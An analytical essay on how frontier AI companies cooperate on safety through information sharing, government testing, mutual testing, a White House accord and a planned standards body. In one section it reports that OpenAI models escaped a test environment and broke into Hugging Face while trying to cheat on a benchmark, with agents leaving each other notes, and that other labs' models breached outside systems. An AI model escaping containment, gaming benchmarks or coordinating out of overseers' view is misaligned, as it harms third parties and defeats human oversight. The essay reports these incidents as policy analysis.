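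Members can use the information they receive for nine purposes, all limited to safety and security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These include detecting threats, evaluating models, improving safeguards and training models to be safer. This limit matters because competitors can also learn how good a company's model is from a warning about a dangerous capability.

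The Frontier Model Forum reports in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that the first year went well. It says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, and that the agreement helped the Forum develop guidance and test data on prompts that could serve both harmless and dangerous ends. The Forum plans to try sharing with companies that aren't members.

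Neither of the Forum's 2026 updates includes any numbers. Outsiders can't tell how many warnings members shared, how many led to a repair, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them, as happened in the US government's scheme for sharing signs of cyberattacks. The Forum could publish these figures without revealing any jailbreaks.

In April 2026, members also began cooperating against the copying of their models. A copier can ask a model a huge number of questions and train a cheaper one on the answers. If one company recognises a copier's accounts and warns the others, each can protect its own business by blocking the copier. This may also improve safety, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. But members would want to stop copying even if they thought a catastrophe was impossible, so this cooperation is weak evidence that they would tell each other about an embarrassing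 fault in their own models.

### Sharing that creates a duty to report

The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting requirements. Suppose a developer finds a way around its own safeguards. Telling the other members costs it 10,000 in staff time, but staying in the scheme brings it warnings worth 30,000. If telling them also obliged it to file an official report that cost 50,000 in legal work, the developer would do better to keep quiet.

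Legislators can largely avoid this by making the incident itself trigger the duty to report. A developer whose model broke into another company's system would then have to report the break-in whether or not it had told the Forum, so staying silent there would not avoid the legal work. The developer might still worry that its messages to other members would be used as evidence of what it knew and when.

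The Forum also argues that near misses and minor incidents should be reported voluntarily, because a very broad duty to report would overwhelm regulators. Pilots' reports to NASA suggest that people will describe near misses voluntarily if it is safe to do so. But the Forum's members would have to file the compulsory reports, so they would benefit from a narrow definition of an incident.

### Government testing before release

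CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let its predecessor test their models, and by May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreements with CAISI too. The companies provide access and some staff time, and taxpayers pay for the testers.

In August the government added a broader voluntary review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release. The companies that met officials at the White House agreed to the arrangement, but the government does not plan to publish it. The review reportedly covers only closed models, not "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. It applies to models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly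 defined either term.

Taking part could put a company at a disadvantage. A month's delay matters when competitors release new models every few weeks, and the company's own employees would reportedly have limited access to the model during the review. But taking part may also attract customers. Nolan found that smaller developers and those working on open models feared customers would come to prefer "government-approved" closed ones. If these developers are right, the review gives companies a selective incentive to take part, regardless of how dangerous they think their models are.

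The secrecy makes it very hard to notice when a company stops taking part. If a developer released a powerful model without submitting it, the public would not know whether the company had broken its word or the model had never qualified for review. The government could publish the names of the models it has reviewed while keeping the test results secret.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were trying to cheat on a benchmark, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving notes for each other in an internal software repository. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations'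 systems during tests.

OpenAI paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). This was one of OpenAI's most expensive responses, and it involved no other company.

In September, news emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic had been negotiating to test each other's models. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, describes a legally binding agreement under which each company would look for weaknesses in the other's commercial models without keeping the data. AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports that it was unclear whether they had finalised the deal before OpenAI's security incidents. No report of a signed contract had appeared by early December.

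OpenAI and Anthropic had already done this once without an emergency. In the summer of 2025, they tested each other's public models and published the results, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported. According to Dataconomy, they gave each other versions with reduced safeguards, which makes it easier to see what a model would do without them.

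The proposed tests would probably not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because they exclude unreleased models and the agents that began leaving each other notes in May were evaluating one. The government's review could also come too late, because officials reportedly want models that are nearly ready to launch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has pledged to do the same. Evaluators with that access could examine a model during development.

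### The White House accord

Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a "super intelligence" safety accord on 29 September, with OpenAI represented by its president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards.

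Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House lunch where executives agreed on the accord's text, but neither signed it, according to Stan (2026) in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. Leaders of the chipmaker AMD and the software company Palantir also attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord contains no penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding".

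The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* notes that the accord's commitments do not appear to go much further than what leading developers had already promised. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory already had all four layers, and that the accord asks for less than the companies had publicly demanded.

In that case, it is odd that the companies later needed a deadline to form a safety team. Some may have had less in place than AI Central assumed, or the deadline may only require them to confirm what they already had. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies met the government's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on the following dates.

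| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Give some of its own staff the job of checking that models are safe |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

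The dates make it easier to hold the companies to their word, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has named its auditor. But there is no deadline for completing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who never finishes. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Six auditors could therefore apply six different standards, and each would be paid by the company it was checking.

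The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, but at the US nuclear operators' institute, every chief executive hears every plant's grade. The AI companies could similarly share their audit results with one another at their regular meetings.

The government's attention may also be temporary. The task force held its first meeting on 15 October, and a White House summary said it was established for 120 days, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. If the 120 days began with that meeting, the task force would expire on 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the last deadline, unless the government extends it. Before then, it is due to develop ways for companies to warn the government of breaches and jailbreaks.

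### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also want to set up their own standards body, reportedly called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They have held working-group meetings since July, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the plan on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

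The AI safety group planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic does not appear to exist yet. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and no launch had been reported by early December.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to model their standards body on FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). But the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and a federal agency supervises it. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight too, but now plan to go ahead without it. A developer that disliked the new body's findings could leave, and one that never joined would still benefit if the body made the public trust AI more.

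### Whether incidents brought the companies in

The break-ins may have frightened companies into cooperating. The accord came about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, and it asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Three of the six signatories had disclosed incidents of this kind. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes self-regulation as Washington's answer to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far.

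However, much of the cooperation began before July 2026, including the Forum's agreement, the first mutual tests and the CAISI agreements. Even the talks on a new testing deal seem to have begun before OpenAI's incidents, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

The companies also had other reasons to take part. Palazzolo and Efrati reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Quietly Teaming Up in Washington* that the two companies were lobbying in July to ensure that government requirements would also apply to competitors behind them, such as Meta and xAI. Both companies mainly sell closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that such companies stand to gain if regulators look more closely at open ones. AI Central suspects that the signatories hope the accord becomes law, because they would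 already comply while smaller competitors would have to pay for new teams and audits.

Investors and regulators may have mattered too. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others over their handling of the incidents. AI Central reports that the investigation had been under way for weeks, so some companies may have known about it when they signed.

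Chance also played a part. The accord grew out of a conversation between Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to each other at a state dinner. Zuckerberg drafted the text and circulated it before the lunch.

The incidents therefore probably influenced the accord's wording and timing, but they did not start the cooperation. A useful test will be whether companies that have never had a break-in put as much into the audits as those that have.

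### Promises kept and dropped

The accord follows an earlier set of voluntary promises to the White House. In July 2023, seven companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems before release, with help from independent experts, and share information about risks, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023). Eight more followed in September, as the White House announced in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple joined in 2024.

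Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The average company earned a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. The average score there was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

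These scores measure what companies had disclosed, which may be less than they had done. A company might guard its weights well and, for good security reasons, not say how. But a promise that outsiders cannot check does little to reassure competitors, so the company could at least let an auditor confirm that the protection exists.

Anthropic's experience shows how hard it is for a company to keep an expensive promise alone. In 2023 it adopted a policy of pausing development of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that such commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The company also argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace.

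This argument has some merit. If one of five equally advanced developers pauses for six months, the other four can still release a dangerous model, and only the one that paused loses anything by it. But every developer could use the same reasoning to excuse itself by pointing to the others. Outsiders also lose a clear standard that they could have held Anthropic to.

Chris Painter of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, told *Time* he was concerned that danger might now build up gradually without any single moment setting off an alarm. In November, more than a thousand people signed a statement, organised by the Center for AI Safety, that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision as one of their reasons.

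### Competition law

Anthropic's objection to pausing alone would not apply to an agreement that took effect only if Anthropic's main competitors also signed. But such an agreement might be illegal, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could closely resemble that, whatever its purpose.

Amodei has called for companies to work together to "pace the frontier", and has said the government would need to grant a narrow waiver for safety discussions. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to make their products worse and improve them more slowly. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the accord's promise of regular meetings might in effect serve as the waiver, which could make it the most important part of the document. That is uncertain, because the accord is not a law and a court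 could still hear a private claim.

The legal risk depends on what the companies discuss. Telling a competitor about a jailbreak does not restrict anyone's output, and the Forum has designed its procedures to comply with competition law. Testing each other's models should also carry fairly low legal risk. Common standards are riskier, because the largest companies could write requirements that only they can afford. An agreement on how fast to develop new models carries the most risk.

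OpenAI is not waiting for an exemption. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, said collective safety matters more than getting one first, and compared the companies to airlines, which have worked together on safety for decades. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) also describes a Senate proposal, reportedly included in a defence bill, for a limited exemption that would cover sharing data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage. As described, it would protect much of what the Forum already does but not a joint slowdown.

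### After two quiet years

If no model causes a serious incident before the end of 2028, whether each of these arrangements still works then will depend largely on who would notice if a company stopped contributing and what it would save by stopping.

| Arrangement | Who could see a breach | Main cost to the company | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum sharing | Other members, if they notice the silence | Staff time and exposure of its weaknesses | Members |
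| Government testing | Officials | Access to the model, possible delay | Taxpayers for the tests, the company for any delay |
| Mutual testing | The other company | Findings that embarrass it | Each company, for testing the other |
| The accord | The auditor and the company's board | Controls, staff and audits | The company |
| Anthropic's former pledge to pause | Staff, and outsiders if a new model appeared | Falling behind competitors | Anthropic |

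The cooperation against copying would probably survive, because it would still save members money. Sharing jailbreaks also has a good chance of surviving, since people keep finding new ones, which would give members regular work. But companies might keep sending routine warnings while no longer sharing faults that made them look bad, and without published figures nobody outside the Forum would know.

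CAISI, which tests models for the government, depends on a yearly budget that officials could easily cut if they saw no danger. Companies might keep submitting models if customers valued the government's approval, but a review that delayed releases and never found a problem would become unpopular.

Mutual testing would be fragile if it depended only on goodwill. When only two companies take part, neither can skip testing unnoticed, but each is likely to stop if the other does. A contract to test every major model for three years would be safer than one that either company could end after a year without incidents.

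The accord looks the most likely to fade. Its last deadlines come just over four months after the signing, and the task force that set them may not last beyond the winter. The new president elected in 2028 may also have little interest in Trump's agreement. Audits could continue in name while each company chose a cheaper auditor and a narrower set of questions.

The companies could make this less likely by committing in the December and January announcements to yearly audits, each with a completion date and a public statement that it has taken place. They could also agree now on the minimum an auditor must test. Both would be easier to get while people still remember what happened at Hugging Face.
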